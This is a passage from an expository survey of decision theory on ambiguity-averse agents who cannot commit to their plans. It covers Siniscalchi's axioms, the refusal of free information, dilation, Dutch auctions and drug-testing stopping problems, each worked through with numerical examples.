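Gul and Pesendorfer show that in their model the problem arises whenever there are more than three periods and the selves disagree even over small stakes. Other tie-breaking rules that depend only on past consumption lead to similar contradictions. Peleg and Yaari let later behaviour depend on the options the agent has faced as well as on what she consumed. That restores existence, but her behaviour may then jump when the decision problem changes slightly. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, study plans that depend on the past only through the current state. Such plans do not always exist, but over a finite horizon they do when production is uncertain.

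The failure in these two examples is mild. A bonus of 0.201 or a γ of 0.501 comes very close to the best value that the agent cannot quite reach. It matters more to a theorist who needs an exact equilibrium in order to study its properties. (Continuous time brings a separate difficulty, since a deviation that lasts a single instant changes nothing, and He and Zhou consider deviations over short intervals instead.)

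### One agent or many?

Strotz compared the agent's successive selves to a family of brothers in which the oldest allocates the income from an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and that the next oldest will take over. He concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should get what they choose, has no meaning in such a problem.

Gul and Pesendorfer count this against the model. Siniscalchi quotes their complaint that it gives up "the individual as the unit of agency". They add that it makes welfare ambiguous, because there are as many agents as decision points. Suppose that a law forbids the bet on amber in the urn tree with x = 1. The time-0 self gains, because c now leads to the plan worth 2/3, but if the ball is not green, the time-1 self loses the bet she wants. If the two selves are separate people, somebody has to weigh the gain of one against the loss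 of the other. Gul and Pesendorfer also object that the model relies on what the agent expects of herself, which an observer cannot test directly.

Siniscalchi responds by starting from a single preference, the one that the agent has at time 0, and extending it from plans to whole decision trees. An observer could in principle discover this ranking by asking her which tree she would rather face. Let "c open" be the tree in which she must choose c but may later bet on either colour. With x = 1, a sophisticated agent has the ranking

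c then blue ≻ full tree ~ s ≻ c then amber ~ c open

where ≻ means "is better than" and ~ means "is as good as". She would rather commit to blue than to amber, yet having blue available adds nothing to the value of "c open". She must therefore expect to bet on amber. A naive agent would consider "c open" as good as "c then blue".

Siniscalchi's sophistication axiom generalises this pattern. If the self at some later decision point strictly prefers every action in a group to every action outside it, then the agent at the start must be indifferent to deleting the actions outside the group. In the urn tree, the time-1 self strictly prefers amber, so deleting blue must not change the value of "c open".

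Since the axiom applies only to strict preferences, Siniscalchi adds another, called weak commitment, for ties. If the later self is indifferent among all her actions, the agent values the tree as though she could choose among them one step earlier. In the example where both bets are worth 1/16, she must value "c open" as a choice at time 0 between "c then amber" and "c then blue", which is worth 5/6. A further axiom, strategic rationality, applies at the first decision point and requires that options she considers inferior there neither help nor harm her. It rules out temptation and a taste for flexibility.

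Extending the sophistication axiom to cover ties would produce a contradiction in the same example. The agent could delete either colour without changing the value of "c open", so it would be as good as both "c then amber" and "c then blue", although these plans are worth 5/6 and 2/3. More generally, for any later continuation there is a sure payment that the self at that point considers equally good, and the stronger axiom requires the agent at the start to be willing to exchange one for the other. She can then value the tree one step at a time, which makes her dynamically consistent and rules out Ellsberg's choices, provided that every prior gives every piece of news a positive probability. Siniscalchi points out that one of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms is of this stronger kind.

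Siniscalchi's main theorem concerns an agent whose rankings of plans are complete and transitive. Her ranking of trees is also complete and transitive and satisfies the three axioms (sophistication, weak commitment and strategic rationality) if and only if she is indifferent between each tree and any plan that consistent planning selects from it.

Another version of the theorem recovers the agent's later preferences from her ranking of trees at time 0 alone. Suppose that in one tree, after "not green", she can either bet on amber or take a sure payment y. If y is above 1/3, she considers the tree as good as one in which y is the only option. If y is below 1/3, she considers it as good as one in which the bet on amber is the only option. Because she switches at 1/3, we can infer that the bet will be worth 1/3 to her. For the bet on blue, the switch occurs at 0.

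For a maxmin agent, Siniscalchi adds an axiom that produces prior-by-prior updating. If, after some news, the agent finds a plan at least as good as a sure payment y, and the plan pays at least y when the news does not arrive, then she must find the plan at least as good as y at the start. The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least", and there are corresponding conditions for strict preferences. This is a weak form of dynamic consistency because it compares plans only with sure payments, and it allows the reversal in the urn tree. After "not green", the bet on blue is worse than a sure 1/4, but green pays 1, which is more than 1/4, so the axiom does not restrict how she ranks the two at time 0. With this addition, the axioms hold if and only if the agent values every tree by consistent planning, with worst cases taken over the updated priors.

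The theorem gives no reason to be sophisticated and no evidence that people are. The version based on time 0 alone describes what the agent expects of herself. If she expects to bet on amber, her ranking of trees at time 0 is the same whether she would actually bet on amber or blue. An observer can check the expectation only by seeing her choose at time 1, and she never makes that choice if the ball is green. The result also covers only finite trees in which news arrives in a fixed order, although Siniscalchi extended an earlier version to trees in which the agent's actions affect what she learns.

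Siniscalchi argues that the agent's choice at time 0 supports the law against betting on amber, because there is now only one person to consult and she strictly prefers the tree without amber. He accepts that she expects to be unhappy about the law at time 1. But treating her as one person does not explain why her earlier preference should override her later, better-informed one.

Gul and Pesendorfer would avoid the conflict by reinterpreting the choices. On their reading, the agent has the same ranking at every date, and an option she cannot resist makes her worse off simply by being available. The law would then benefit her at time 1 as well as at time 0. This may describe well a smoker who wishes shops did not sell cigarettes. It fits the urn less well, where the agent bets on amber because of what she has learned and has no temptation to resist.

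## Why an agent who cannot commit may refuse free information

A sophisticated agent who foresees that news will change her mind can protect her plan by not hearing it. In the urn tree with a green payoff of 1 and the safe option removed, she can bet now on amber-or-green or on blue-or-green, or she can first learn for free whether the ball is green. If she bets now, she picks blue-or-green, which is worth 2/3. If she waits, she knows she will bet on amber after "not green", and at time 0 that plan is worth 1/3. She would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to hear the news.

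Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that an agent with a single prior never has reason to refuse free information before a decision. Whatever she hears, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without it, and she switches only if another act has a higher expected utility by the same prior. The maxmin agent could also keep her earlier choice, but after hearing the information she will prefer a different act.

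Only some information has this effect. If the agent could learn the exact colour, she would win for certain, so the information would be worth 1/3 to her. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that perfect information never has negative value under the maxmin rule. Once the agent knows the state, the best act is the same under every prior, so her later self has no reason to depart from her plan. Ambiguity aversion can make information worth more than it would be to any agent with a single prior. Suppose that she must bet on blue or on green and cannot toss a coin. Each bet is worth 0 to her, but if she learns the colour first, she wins whenever the ball is not amber, which is worth 2/3. An agent with a single prior already wins with probability at least 1/3 by choosing the better bet, so learning the colour adds at most 1/3.

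### Refusal, commitment and dilation

Wanting to avoid information is different from wanting a binding device, although the two often occur together. Suppose the agent will hear the news whether she likes it or not. As in the urn tree, she would pay for someone to place the bet on blue for her, but here she would pay up to 1/3 because there is no safe option. With that arrangement, the news cannot hurt her, and she would pay nothing to avoid it. Iskandar in effect assumes such an arrangement by defining the value of information through the best policy that the agent can fix before the news arrives. She can choose a policy that ignores the news, so the value of information is never negative.

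Dilation, which concerns probabilities rather than choices, occurs when the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever piece of news arrives. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. Before either toss, the probability that the coins match is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 1/2 for every p. If the first coin lands heads, the probability of a match becomes p, and if it lands tails, 1 − p. Either way, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Heads on the first coin makes a match more likely if p is above 1/2 and less likely if p is below 1/2, and tails has the opposite effect.

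Dilation can lead a sophisticated agent to refuse information. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays 1 if two coin tosses match and a sure 0.4. She values the bet at 0.5 before the first toss and at 0 after seeing it, whichever way the coin lands. Since she would take the sure 0.4 after seeing the first coin, she would pay up to 0.1 beforehand not to see it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this loss of precision conflicts with the result of Ramsey and Good.

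*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a more general case, in which an agent knows the exact probability of one event but nothing about its connection with another. Once she observes the second event, the first could have any probability. A doctor might know that 90% of patients respond to a drug but have no data on how the response varies with blood type. If she allows for every possible relationship between the two, learning a patient's blood type leaves her with no usable probability that the patient will respond. Both predictions then look equally bad, and tossing a coin between them would make her right half the time, whereas predicting a response for everyone would make her right 90% of the time.

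An example from Siniscalchi shows that an agent may welcome information even when it causes dilation. The agent bets on whether a hidden state is α or β, and a correct bet pays 1. Under every prior in her set, a signal matches the state with probability 0.9, but the probability of α ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 across the set.

| Situation | What she does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | bets on either state | 0.05 |
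| Signal, cannot commit | bets against the signal | 0.10 |
| Signal, can commit | follows the signal | 0.90 |

She bets against the signal because of the worst cases she holds after seeing it. Under one of her priors, the signal is always wrong when it points to α. After that signal, a bet on α is therefore worth 0 to her, while a bet on β is worth at least 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The reverse holds if the signal points to β. The probability that the signal is right dilates from exactly 0.9 beforehand to a range from 0 to about 0.95 after either signal. Still, the signal is worth 0.05 to her even without commitment, so she accepts it. In the urn tree, she refuses the news although no dilation occurs, because hearing "green" would determine the outcome of every bet.

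### Is the refusal irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's case against Ellsberg's choices, made in 2009, also relies on this refusal. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent prefers amber to blue and blue-or-green to amber-or-green, and she values a plan as the act it amounts to.
2. After "not green", she bets either on blue or on amber.
3. If she bets on blue, she ignores a relevant fact, since the prize on green can no longer matter and she would have bet on amber without it.
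4. If she bets on amber without having foreseen it, she reverses her own plan.
5. If she foresees the bet on amber, she will pay to avoid free information.
6. Each of these is irrational, so the preferences in the first step are irrational too.

Siniscalchi disputes the last step for information, because accepting the news also changes which plans the agent can carry out. If she bets now, she can choose either amber-or-green or blue-or-green. If she waits for the news, she will end up with amber-or-green. Both bets pay the same on green, so the news adds no new plan, and accepting it only removes her favourite. In the signal example, accepting adds plans that depend on the signal and removes those that do not, so she has to weigh one against the other. On this account, an agent who refuses information gives it up to gain commitment. People whose patience changes with time can have the same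 reason to stay ignorant.

This is a good answer to the charge that she is acting against her own interests as she sees them. A critic may reply that the self she is guarding against has the same goals and knows more. The size of the fee also looks odd. If she pays 0.3 to avoid the news, she is left with 0.37 whatever the urn holds, and she would have done better by waiting and betting on amber with any urn that has fewer than 57 blue balls. But she would pay the same fee in Ellsberg's original problem, where no news arrives, to exchange a bet on amber-or-green for one on blue-or-green. The fee reflects how wide her set of priors is. If she were sure that the probability of blue lay within 0.01 of 1/3, she would pay at most 0.01 in either problem. So someone who accepts the one-shot choices has no separate reason to object to the fee. That leaves the dispute over whether a reasonable agent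 can disagree with her later self at all.

### Information that costs other information

Hill rejects the earlier claim that a dynamically consistent agent with Ellsberg's preferences would refuse the news. His test of consistency covers only the signals that the agent herself expects. If she would rank g at least as high as f after each of them, she must rank g at least as high as f now, and strictly higher if she would rank it strictly higher after any of them.

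Ellsberg's choices can pass this test. Hill shows this with a numerical example about an investor and a drug trial, which translates directly to the urn. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to hearing nothing, between 1/12 and 1/6 to hearing "green", and the rest to hearing "not green". She would favour blue-or-green after silence and amber-or-green after "not green", so the test does not determine her present ranking. Combining her later beliefs with the signal probabilities gives blue-or-green a value of 19/36 and amber-or-green 14/36, which is Ellsberg's ranking.

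If the agent accepts an offer to learn whether the ball is green, she knows she will hear "green" or "not green", and consistency then requires a set of priors suited to that news. If she refuses, she may keep Ellsberg's set. Hill therefore thinks it is a mistake to use the same set of priors for both options, as the case for refusal does. He compares the choice to buying insurance, where a buyer should judge each policy by the probability of damage if she takes it out.

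Hill proves that a consistent maxmin agent accepts the offer whatever bets are available if and only if her set of priors after accepting lies inside the set she would hold after refusing. In particular, if she already expects some news and can choose only whether to bet before or after it, she never prefers to bet before.

Suppose instead that she expects to hear whether the ball is amber, and someone offers to tell her whether it is green. If she would hear both, she will know the exact colour, and she accepts. If the offer replaces what she was going to hear, she may refuse. Suppose she must bet on either amber or blue, with nothing paid on green, and the probability of hearing "green" lies between 1/5 and 3/5. Refusing is worth 1/3 to her. Accepting is worth only 2/15, because in the worst case the ball is green with probability 3/5 and she wins with probability 1/3 otherwise. Hill concludes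 that an agent turns down information only when accepting it means losing other information she had expected, which is a sensible reason.

That explanation fits this example better than it fits the urn tree, where refusing the news means hearing nothing. Consistency requires that, after accepting, her set combine every probability g of green that she allows with every probability r of amber given "not green". The overall probability of amber is (1 − g)r, which she knows is 1/3, so neither g nor r can vary, and the set must shrink to a single distribution. The offer of news would therefore have to remove all her ambiguity before she heard anything. Otherwise she must either doubt that the urn holds 30 amber balls or fail Hill's test of consistency. If she does come to doubt it, she may refuse the news to protect her knowledge of the urn, not any message she expected.

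Hill's insurance analogy has the same weakness. Insurance can raise the probability of damage, because an insured owner takes less care, but offering the agent information doesn't change the contents of the urn.

### How a seller can profit

In a descending-price (Dutch) auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. As it falls, each bidder learns that no rival has accepted the prices so far. A bidder who waits for a lower price cannot avoid this information, and the seller chose the format that supplies it. Auster and Kellner (2019), in *Robust Bidding and Revenue in Descending Price Auctions*, study bidders who judge their prospects by the worst of several distributions of their rivals' values. They find that the information changes the worst case and makes bidders accept at higher prices.

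In a small example, a bidder values an object at 10 and has one rival. The rival's value is high, medium or low with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in scenario A, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in scenario B. The bidder can accept a price of 6, just before a medium rival would, or 4, just before a low rival would.

1. Before the auction, the plan to accept at 6 wins with probability at least 0.4 and is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The plan to wait for 4 wins with probability at least 0.3 and is worth 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Scenario A is the worst case for both, and she plans to wait.
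2. The price reaches 6 and nobody has bought, so the rival's value is not high. The probability that it is low is now 0.75 in scenario A and 0.5 in scenario B.
3. Scenario B has become the worst case for waiting, which is now worth 6 × 0.5 = 3. Accepting is worth 4, so she buys at 6.

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays her own bid, she would learn nothing during the auction and would bid 4. An agent with a single prior would bid the same in both formats.

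A seller who designs the auction for such bidders can do far better. Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A dynamic mechanism and surplus extraction under ambiguity*, show that a simple variation on a Dutch auction with discrete price steps can extract almost all of the bidders' surplus, which is the difference between what the object is worth to them and what they pay. Their bidders have epsilon-contamination preferences, meaning that each bidder gives most of the weight to one reference distribution and lets the remaining share, epsilon, follow any distribution.

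A simplified auction shows why this causes such a large loss. A bidder values the object at 0.8. She puts weight 0.9 on her rival's value being uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight of 0.1 could lie anywhere. The rival buys as soon as the price falls to the rival's own value. At each price, the seller offers the object to the bidder first and then to the rival, and lowers the price by 0.001 if neither buys.

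1. Before the auction, the plan to accept at price p is worth about (0.8 − p) × 0.9p, because in the worst case the unexplained tenth lies entirely above p. The best price is 0.4, and the plan is worth 0.144.
2. Once the auction is under way, the worst case for waiting one more step is that the unexplained tenth lies exactly where the rival would buy at the current price. The bidder then has at least a 10% chance of losing the object, in return for saving 0.001.
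3. At the lowest price she would certainly accept. One step earlier, she knows this, and waiting is not worth a 10% risk, so she accepts there too. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step where she stands to gain more than 0.009.
4. She therefore accepts at 0.79 or above and keeps at most 0.01. Smaller price steps would leave her with even less.

At the start, the unexplained tenth can hurt her plan only once. During the auction, it can hurt her again at each price, because every time the rival fails to buy, the worst case becomes that the rival buys at the next price. Foresight makes her worse off here, since a naive bidder would keep planning to wait for 0.4 and would give in at about 0.56, well below what the sophisticated bidder pays.

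According to Bose and Daripa, no one-shot auction earns the seller as much as asking bidders repeatedly, even when the bidders are ambiguity-averse, because in a one-shot auction all participating bidders except those with the lowest value keep some surplus. This limits the revelation principle, which economists routinely use to replace any selling procedure with a single round of truthful reports.

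The near-total loss depends on how wide a range of scenarios the bidder considers. If every scenario spreads the rival's value smoothly, the risk of waiting one step shrinks as the step gets smaller, and she keeps part of the surplus. She would also avoid the loss if, before the auction began, she could give an agent a binding instruction to accept at 0.4.

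## Learning before an irreversible decision: a maxmin agent's equilibrium

Bidders in a Dutch auction learn at no cost from each price that nobody accepts. Often, though, learning is costly, and an agent must decide when to stop. A company testing a drug, for example, must eventually launch it or drop it. Economists call this the Wald problem, after the statistician Abraham Wald. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) solves it for a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior, foresees her own reversals and cannot commit. She tends to keep learning for too long. If she perceives enough ambiguity, she may also stop too early, to prevent her later selves from learning for too long.

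### The stopping rule with a single prior

The state is either R (the drug works) or L (it does not), and the agent has two irreversible actions, r (launch) and ℓ (drop). Waiting lowers the agent's payoff by c per unit of time. If R is true, conclusive proof arrives at rate λ, so the chance that it arrives in a short time dt is λ·dt. If L is true, no proof ever arrives. In the example below, the right action gives a payoff of 1, the wrong one gives 0, λ = 1 and c = 0.1.

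Let p be the probability that an agent with a single prior assigns to R. Until proof arrives, the log-odds of p fall at the constant rate λ. When she is about to drop the drug, searching for a further dt costs c·dt and raises her payoff from 0 to 1 with probability λp·dt. She therefore searches as long as λp is greater than c, and drops the drug when p reaches c/λ = 0.1. If her initial p is above about 0.84, she launches at once, and if c were 0.5 or more, she would never search.

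Now consider a plan to search for at most T units of time, launch if proof arrives and drop the drug otherwise. Its expected payoff in each state is

- 1 − 0.1T in state L, where she always makes the right choice but pays for the whole search;
- 0.9(1 − e^(−T)) in state R, where proof arrives in time with probability 1 − e^(−T), and the expected cost is 0.1 times the same number.

An agent with a prior of 0.5 takes ln 9 ≈ 2.20 units of time to reach a belief of 0.1. Her plan is worth 0.790.

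### Why later selves search for too long

The maxmin agent starts with an interval of priors for R. While no proof arrives, updating moves the interval towards 0 but leaves its width in log-odds, Δ, unchanged. In this example, the interval initially runs from 0.5 to 0.73, so Δ is about 1.

A longer search lowers her payoff in L and raises it in R. The two payoffs are equal, at 0.790, when T is about 2.10. If she has more than 2.10 units left to search, the worst case is that R is unlikely, because she will probably pay for a long search that finds nothing. If she has less, the worst case is that R is likely, because she may drop a drug that works. The worst case therefore changes as she nears the end of the search, even if she keeps to her plan.

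1. At the start, the worst case is the lowest belief, 0.5. Her best plan is to search for 2.20 units of time, until that belief has fallen to 0.1.
2. After 0.10 units the lowest belief is 0.476, the belief at which an agent with a single prior would search for exactly 2.10 more units. From then on, the interval contains 0.476, and the best plan is always to search for another 2.10 units. She postpones the end of the search for a full unit of time.
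3. After 1.10 units, the highest belief has itself fallen to 0.476 and becomes the worst case.
4. At 2.20 units, when she had planned to stop, her beliefs run from 0.10 to 0.23. She continues until the highest belief reaches 0.1, at 3.20 units.

She overruns her plan by Δ/λ, which is 1 unit here. At the start, she values the plan she would commit to at 0.790 and the search that takes place at 0.772. A sophisticated agent foresees the overrun but searches anyway, because in the worst case launching at once is worth only 0.5 and dropping the drug 0.27.

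Auster and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion could explain behaviour that looks like the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with a project because one has already invested in it. In their model, past spending does not influence the agent, who continues only because she cannot rule out R. A long search is not by itself evidence of ambiguity, because an agent with a single prior of 0.73 would also search for 3.20 units.

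### An equilibrium in continuous time

Since Δ is constant, the highest belief, q, determines the whole interval, and a strategy can depend on q alone. For each q, it specifies a probability m of stopping at once, a rate ν of stopping at random while searching, and a probability ρ of choosing r if she stops. Let V(p, q) be the value, under belief p, of following the strategy from q onwards. It is the average of the strategy's payoffs in R and L, with weights p and 1 − p. The worst-case belief is therefore one end of the interval, unless the two payoffs are equal.

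Auster and colleagues begin with a weak definition, which they call a pseudo equilibrium. For every q there must be a worst-case belief π(q), one that minimises V(p, q) over the interval, with three properties:

- at π(q), stopping at once is worth no more than following the strategy;
- the two are worth the same if the strategy stops at q with positive probability or at a positive rate;
- if she stops, she takes an action that is best at π(q).

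This definition admits absurd strategies, including one that always stops immediately, because if every later self will stop, a self who deviates searches for only an instant and has no chance of finding proof. In the example, an agent with beliefs from 0.5 to 0.73 would launch immediately for a value of 0.5, although searching is worth 0.772.

To exclude such strategies, Auster and colleagues let each self control her actions for a short period ε, after which the later selves follow the proposed strategy. They then let ε shrink to zero and require the proposed strategy to be the limit of the best short commitments. This leads to conditions on the rate at which value changes. Let U_ρ(p) be the expected payoff from stopping and choosing r with probability ρ, and let η(x) = −λx(1 − x) be the speed at which a belief x moves when no proof arrives. For the example's payoffs, define

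G = m·[U_ρ(p) − V] + (1 − m)·[−c + ν(U_ρ(p) − V) + λp(1 − V) + η(p)·∂V/∂p + η(q)·∂V/∂q]

where V and its derivatives are those of V(p, q) just below q. The first bracket is the gain from stopping at once. The second is the rate of gain from searching: the cost, the chance of stopping at random, the chance of finding proof, and the change in value as beliefs move. An intrapersonal equilibrium is a pseudo equilibrium that also satisfies three conditions at every q.

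1. At the equilibrium strategy and at p = π(q), G equals 0, so V correctly states what the strategy is worth.
2. Given p = π(q), the agent's m, ν and ρ maximise G.
3. Given her m, ν and ρ, the belief π(q) minimises G over the interval.

Conditions 2 and 3 together describe a saddle point, where the agent does her best against the worst-case belief and that belief is the worst for what she does. The last two terms of G distinguish it from ordinary dynamic programming. With a single prior, one number describes both what the agent believes and where she is in the problem. Here, q determines what later selves will do, while p is the belief by which the current self judges their actions. Her own belief, once updated, may differ from the one her next self will regard as the worst.

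The strategy that always stops fails the second condition. Suppose q is 0.4, so she drops the drug and V equals 1 − p. The second bracket is then λq − c = 0.3, so she would gain by searching even briefly. Auster and colleagues prove that a pseudo equilibrium with a sufficiently smooth value function satisfies the conditions if it is a limit of short commitments. The converse holds when only one strategy satisfies the conditions.

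*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) proposes another solution concept for stopping problems of this kind, which it describes as still lacking a widely accepted one. Its definition applies to any preferences and gives a unique answer once a rule for ties is fixed. The rule is either to stop or to continue when stopping now is worth the same as the best later stopping time.

### Searching, quitting at random, and searching again

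In the example's equilibrium for Δ = 1, the agent drops the drug if her highest belief is at most 0.1, launches if her lowest belief is above about 0.83, and otherwise searches. A wider interval adds a range in which she sometimes quits early. The equilibrium for Δ = 3 is as follows.

| Highest belief q | What she does | Worst-case belief |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | drops the drug | highest |
| 0.10 to 0.476 | searches | highest |
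| 0.476 to 0.889 | searches, but drops the drug at random at a rate of 0.21 to 0.29 | between the two ends |
| 0.889 to 0.988 | searches | lowest |
| above 0.988 | launches | lowest |

Because q only falls while she searches, she can work backwards from the top of the table. When q is at most 0.476, she follows the rule that is best for the highest belief, as she does in the final stage of the overrun above.

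At q = 0.476, continuing to search yields 0.790 in either state. Just above that, the remaining search is slightly longer, so the plan yields less in L than in R and the lowest belief becomes the worst case. When Δ is 3, that belief is only about 0.04, and dropping the drug is worth 0.96, so she would rather quit. But if she were certain to quit, the worst case would be the highest belief, about 0.476. Dropping the drug is then worth only 0.52, so she would rather search. Therefore, neither quitting for certain nor searching for certain is an equilibrium.

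She resolves this by searching but quitting at random, at a rate ν that gives her the same payoff in both states. Dropping the drug is right in L and wrong in R, so quitting at rate ν adds ν more to her payoff in L than in R. Searching adds λ(1 − V) more in R than in L, because only in R can proof arrive and raise her payoff from V to 1. The two effects cancel if ν = λ(1 − V), which is about 0.21 at q = 0.476. At higher q she expects a longer process and V is lower, so ν is higher.

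This happens only if dropping the drug is better than continuing to search at the lowest belief. When the highest belief is 0.476, the lowest must therefore be below 0.21, which is the case when Δ exceeds about 1.23. At still higher q, in the fourth row of the table, searching is better even at the lowest belief, so she searches without interruption until she reaches the range where she may quit.

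An agent who starts with beliefs from 0.18 to 0.82 is in that range from the outset. If no proof arrives, she has about a one-in-three chance of quitting within the first 1.60 units of time. If she has not quit by then, she searches for up to 2.10 more units, so the longest search is 3.70. Judged at the start, this strategy is worth 0.727. Unless proof arrives, a naive agent always searches for 3.70 units, which is worth 0.675, and an agent who could commit would search for 2.10 and get 0.790.

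With more ambiguity, the first moment at which she might quit comes earlier and the last comes later. She also responds less to the facts. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1, she learns nothing from the absence of proof. She quits at a constant rate of about 0.32 for as long as she searches, and her strategy is worth 0.684 in either state. If the true probability of R were 0.1, she would search for 2.9 units on average, while an agent who knew that probability would drop the drug at once.

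When the search cost c is between 0.25 and 0.5 and ambiguity is large, there is a range of beliefs in which she doesn't search and chooses at random between launching and dropping. There are then many equilibria, which differ in where that range begins. Auster and colleagues select the one in which every self is at least as well off as in any other, because selves who could coordinate would choose it. The equilibrium is unique when c is below 0.25 or at least 0.5.

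### Can a coin toss remove ambiguity?

Quitting at random hedges against not knowing the state. The agent cannot randomise in the urn tree, but allowing her to do so shows the same effect in a simpler setting. Suppose that after "not green" she tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on amber and betting on blue. She then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the number of blue balls, whereas the bet on amber alone is worth 1/3 and the bet on blue alone is worth 0. No other mixture of the two bets is worth more to her.

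Allowing the coin also changes her choice at time 0. When green pays 1, the plan "c then toss" is as good as the safe option s, since both are worth 1 on green and 1/2 on amber or blue. Choosing c therefore no longer leaves her with 1/3. Randomising reduces her loss from the conflict, but she would still prefer to commit to blue, which is worth 2/3, and she still departs from that plan at time 1.

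Howard Raiffa used this effect in 1961 to argue against Ellsberg's choices. He argued that someone betting on an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions can let a coin pick the colour, so she has no reason to pay to switch to an urn that she knows is half red. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Raiffa assumes that the agent believes the toss removes the ambiguity, that she may choose the colour, which Ellsberg's questions did not allow, and that she will do what the coin tells her.

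The first objection depends on how she evaluates the toss. She can consider her chance of winning for each colour of ball, which is always 1/2, or what she will hold after each side of the coin. In the urn tree, heads leaves her with a bet on amber worth 1/3 and tails with a bet on blue worth 0, so the toss is worth 1/6 on the second view. Saito considers both views legitimate and gives the first a weight δ between 0 and 1. The toss is then worth δ/2 + (1 − δ)/6 = 1/6 + δ/3, and she prefers it to the bet on amber only if δ is above 1/2. An observer could infer δ from how much she values the option to choose between the bets.

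Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, relate the question to timing. Economists often picture ambiguity as a game against nature, an opponent who picks the prior. The coin hedges if nature must choose before the coin lands, but not if nature can choose afterwards. In Ke and Zhang's model, nature first chooses one of several sets of priors and picks a prior from that set only after the agent has moved, so randomising may remove part of the ambiguity.

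Saito's third objection matters most for an agent who cannot commit, because tossing a coin gives her another plan that she will want to abandon. If the coin selects blue, she will want to bet on amber instead. Similarly, in the Wald problem with Δ = 3 and a highest belief of 0.6, dropping the drug is worth 0.4 in the worst case, while continuing to search is worth about 0.76. If her random device selects quitting, she would rather keep searching. The equilibrium requires her to evaluate the strategy before she sees the result of the randomization, and then to obey that result. This fits poorly with a model in which she otherwise cannot commit, even for a moment.

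Auster and colleagues recognise that their solution depends on this assumption and also study an agent who never randomises. If payoffs are symmetric and ambiguity is large enough, she still quits early, but only at one isolated value of q, and she searches on either side of it. The ambiguity required can be very large. In the example, an agent with beliefs from 0.18 to 0.82 who cannot randomise never quits early and searches for the full 3.70 units. She would quit early only if her initial interval ran from about 0.0004 to 0.9996. Searching too long is therefore a much more robust result than quitting early, since it does not depend on randomising.

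### Noisy signals and a choice of what to look for

Conclusive proof is an unusual kind of evidence. Auster and colleagues also analyse an agent who watches a noisy signal whose average depends on the state, so that her beliefs can move either way. With a single prior and symmetric payoffs, she searches until her belief reaches one of two boundaries. (Epstein and Ji find that two boundaries also describe a maxmin agent whose set of priors is rectangular, and who therefore never reverses her plan.)

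If the agent's set is not rectangular and Δ is small, she again has two boundaries. Near each, her worst case is the belief in the interval closest to the middle, so her earlier selves would find her too reluctant to stop. Unlike in the drug example, she stops slightly before an agent with that single belief would. Searching is less attractive to her because the evidence might reverse and take her to the opposite boundary, where she would search for longer than she now thinks best.

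If Δ is large and the search cost is low, she again quits at random in the middle range, but she chooses the action suited to the state she thinks less likely, which is r when her beliefs lean slightly towards L and ℓ when they lean towards R. This protects her if that state is the true one, because the evidence would then take a long time to convince her. The equations have the same structure as before, but the point at which random quitting ends no longer follows from the single-prior solution and has to be calculated separately.

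Another extension lets the agent look for proof of L as well as proof of R, as a mathematician can look for either a counterexample to a conjecture or a proof of it. With the payoffs and costs of the drug example, an agent whose interval contains 1/2 divides her effort equally. In both states, proof then arrives at rate 1/2 and takes 2 units of time on average, so the strategy is worth 0.8. Because the absence of proof is equally likely in R and L, her beliefs do not change while she searches, and she continues until she finds proof.

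### When agents act too early and when they act too late

The drug company searches for too long, but the bidder in a Dutch auction buys too soon. Auster and Kellner (2023), in *Timing decisions under model uncertainty*, explain what determines whether an agent acts too late or too soon. In their problem, the payoff from acting grows with time, but the agent gets nothing if a time limit arrives first. For example, a start-up improving a product before launch may lose the market to a competitor.

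The agent considers several models. Model m gives an expected payoff u_m(t) from acting at time t and a hazard rate h_m(t), the rate at which the limit arrives at t if it has not arrived already. Waiting for a moment gains u_m′(t) and risks losing h_m(t)·u_m(t). For a maxmin agent, the gain from waiting is the smallest value of

u_m′(t) − h_m(t)·u_m(t)

but only among the models that give the lowest payoff from acting now. Models that promise more from acting now have no influence on whether she waits another moment.

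If the payoff from acting is the same under every model, all the models are relevant to the agent, and the one with the highest hazard rate determines her decision. She then acts as soon as acting is optimal under any model, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Suppose that launching at time t gives a payoff of 1 + t. One consultant expects a competitor to appear at a constant rate of 0.2. Another is sure that none will appear before time 2, but expects a rate of 0.4 after that.

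1. The first consultant would launch at time 4, and the second at time 2.
2. At the start, launching at time 2 is worth 3·e^(−0.4), or 2.01, in the worst case, which is the first consultant's. Launching at time 4 is worth 2.25 according to both, and this is her best plan.
3. At time 2 no competitor has appeared, so the early risk that the first consultant warned of is over. Only the rate from now on matters, and the second consultant's is higher. She launches at once.

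The agent acts too early, and anticipating this does not help, because an earlier self can act sooner but cannot make a later self wait. Auster and Kellner prove that this conflict between selves never arises if one model has the highest hazard rate at all times. If no model does, there is always a payoff function for which she acts too early. The Dutch auction fits this case, since a bidder knows what she would gain by buying at each price but not how soon a rival will buy.

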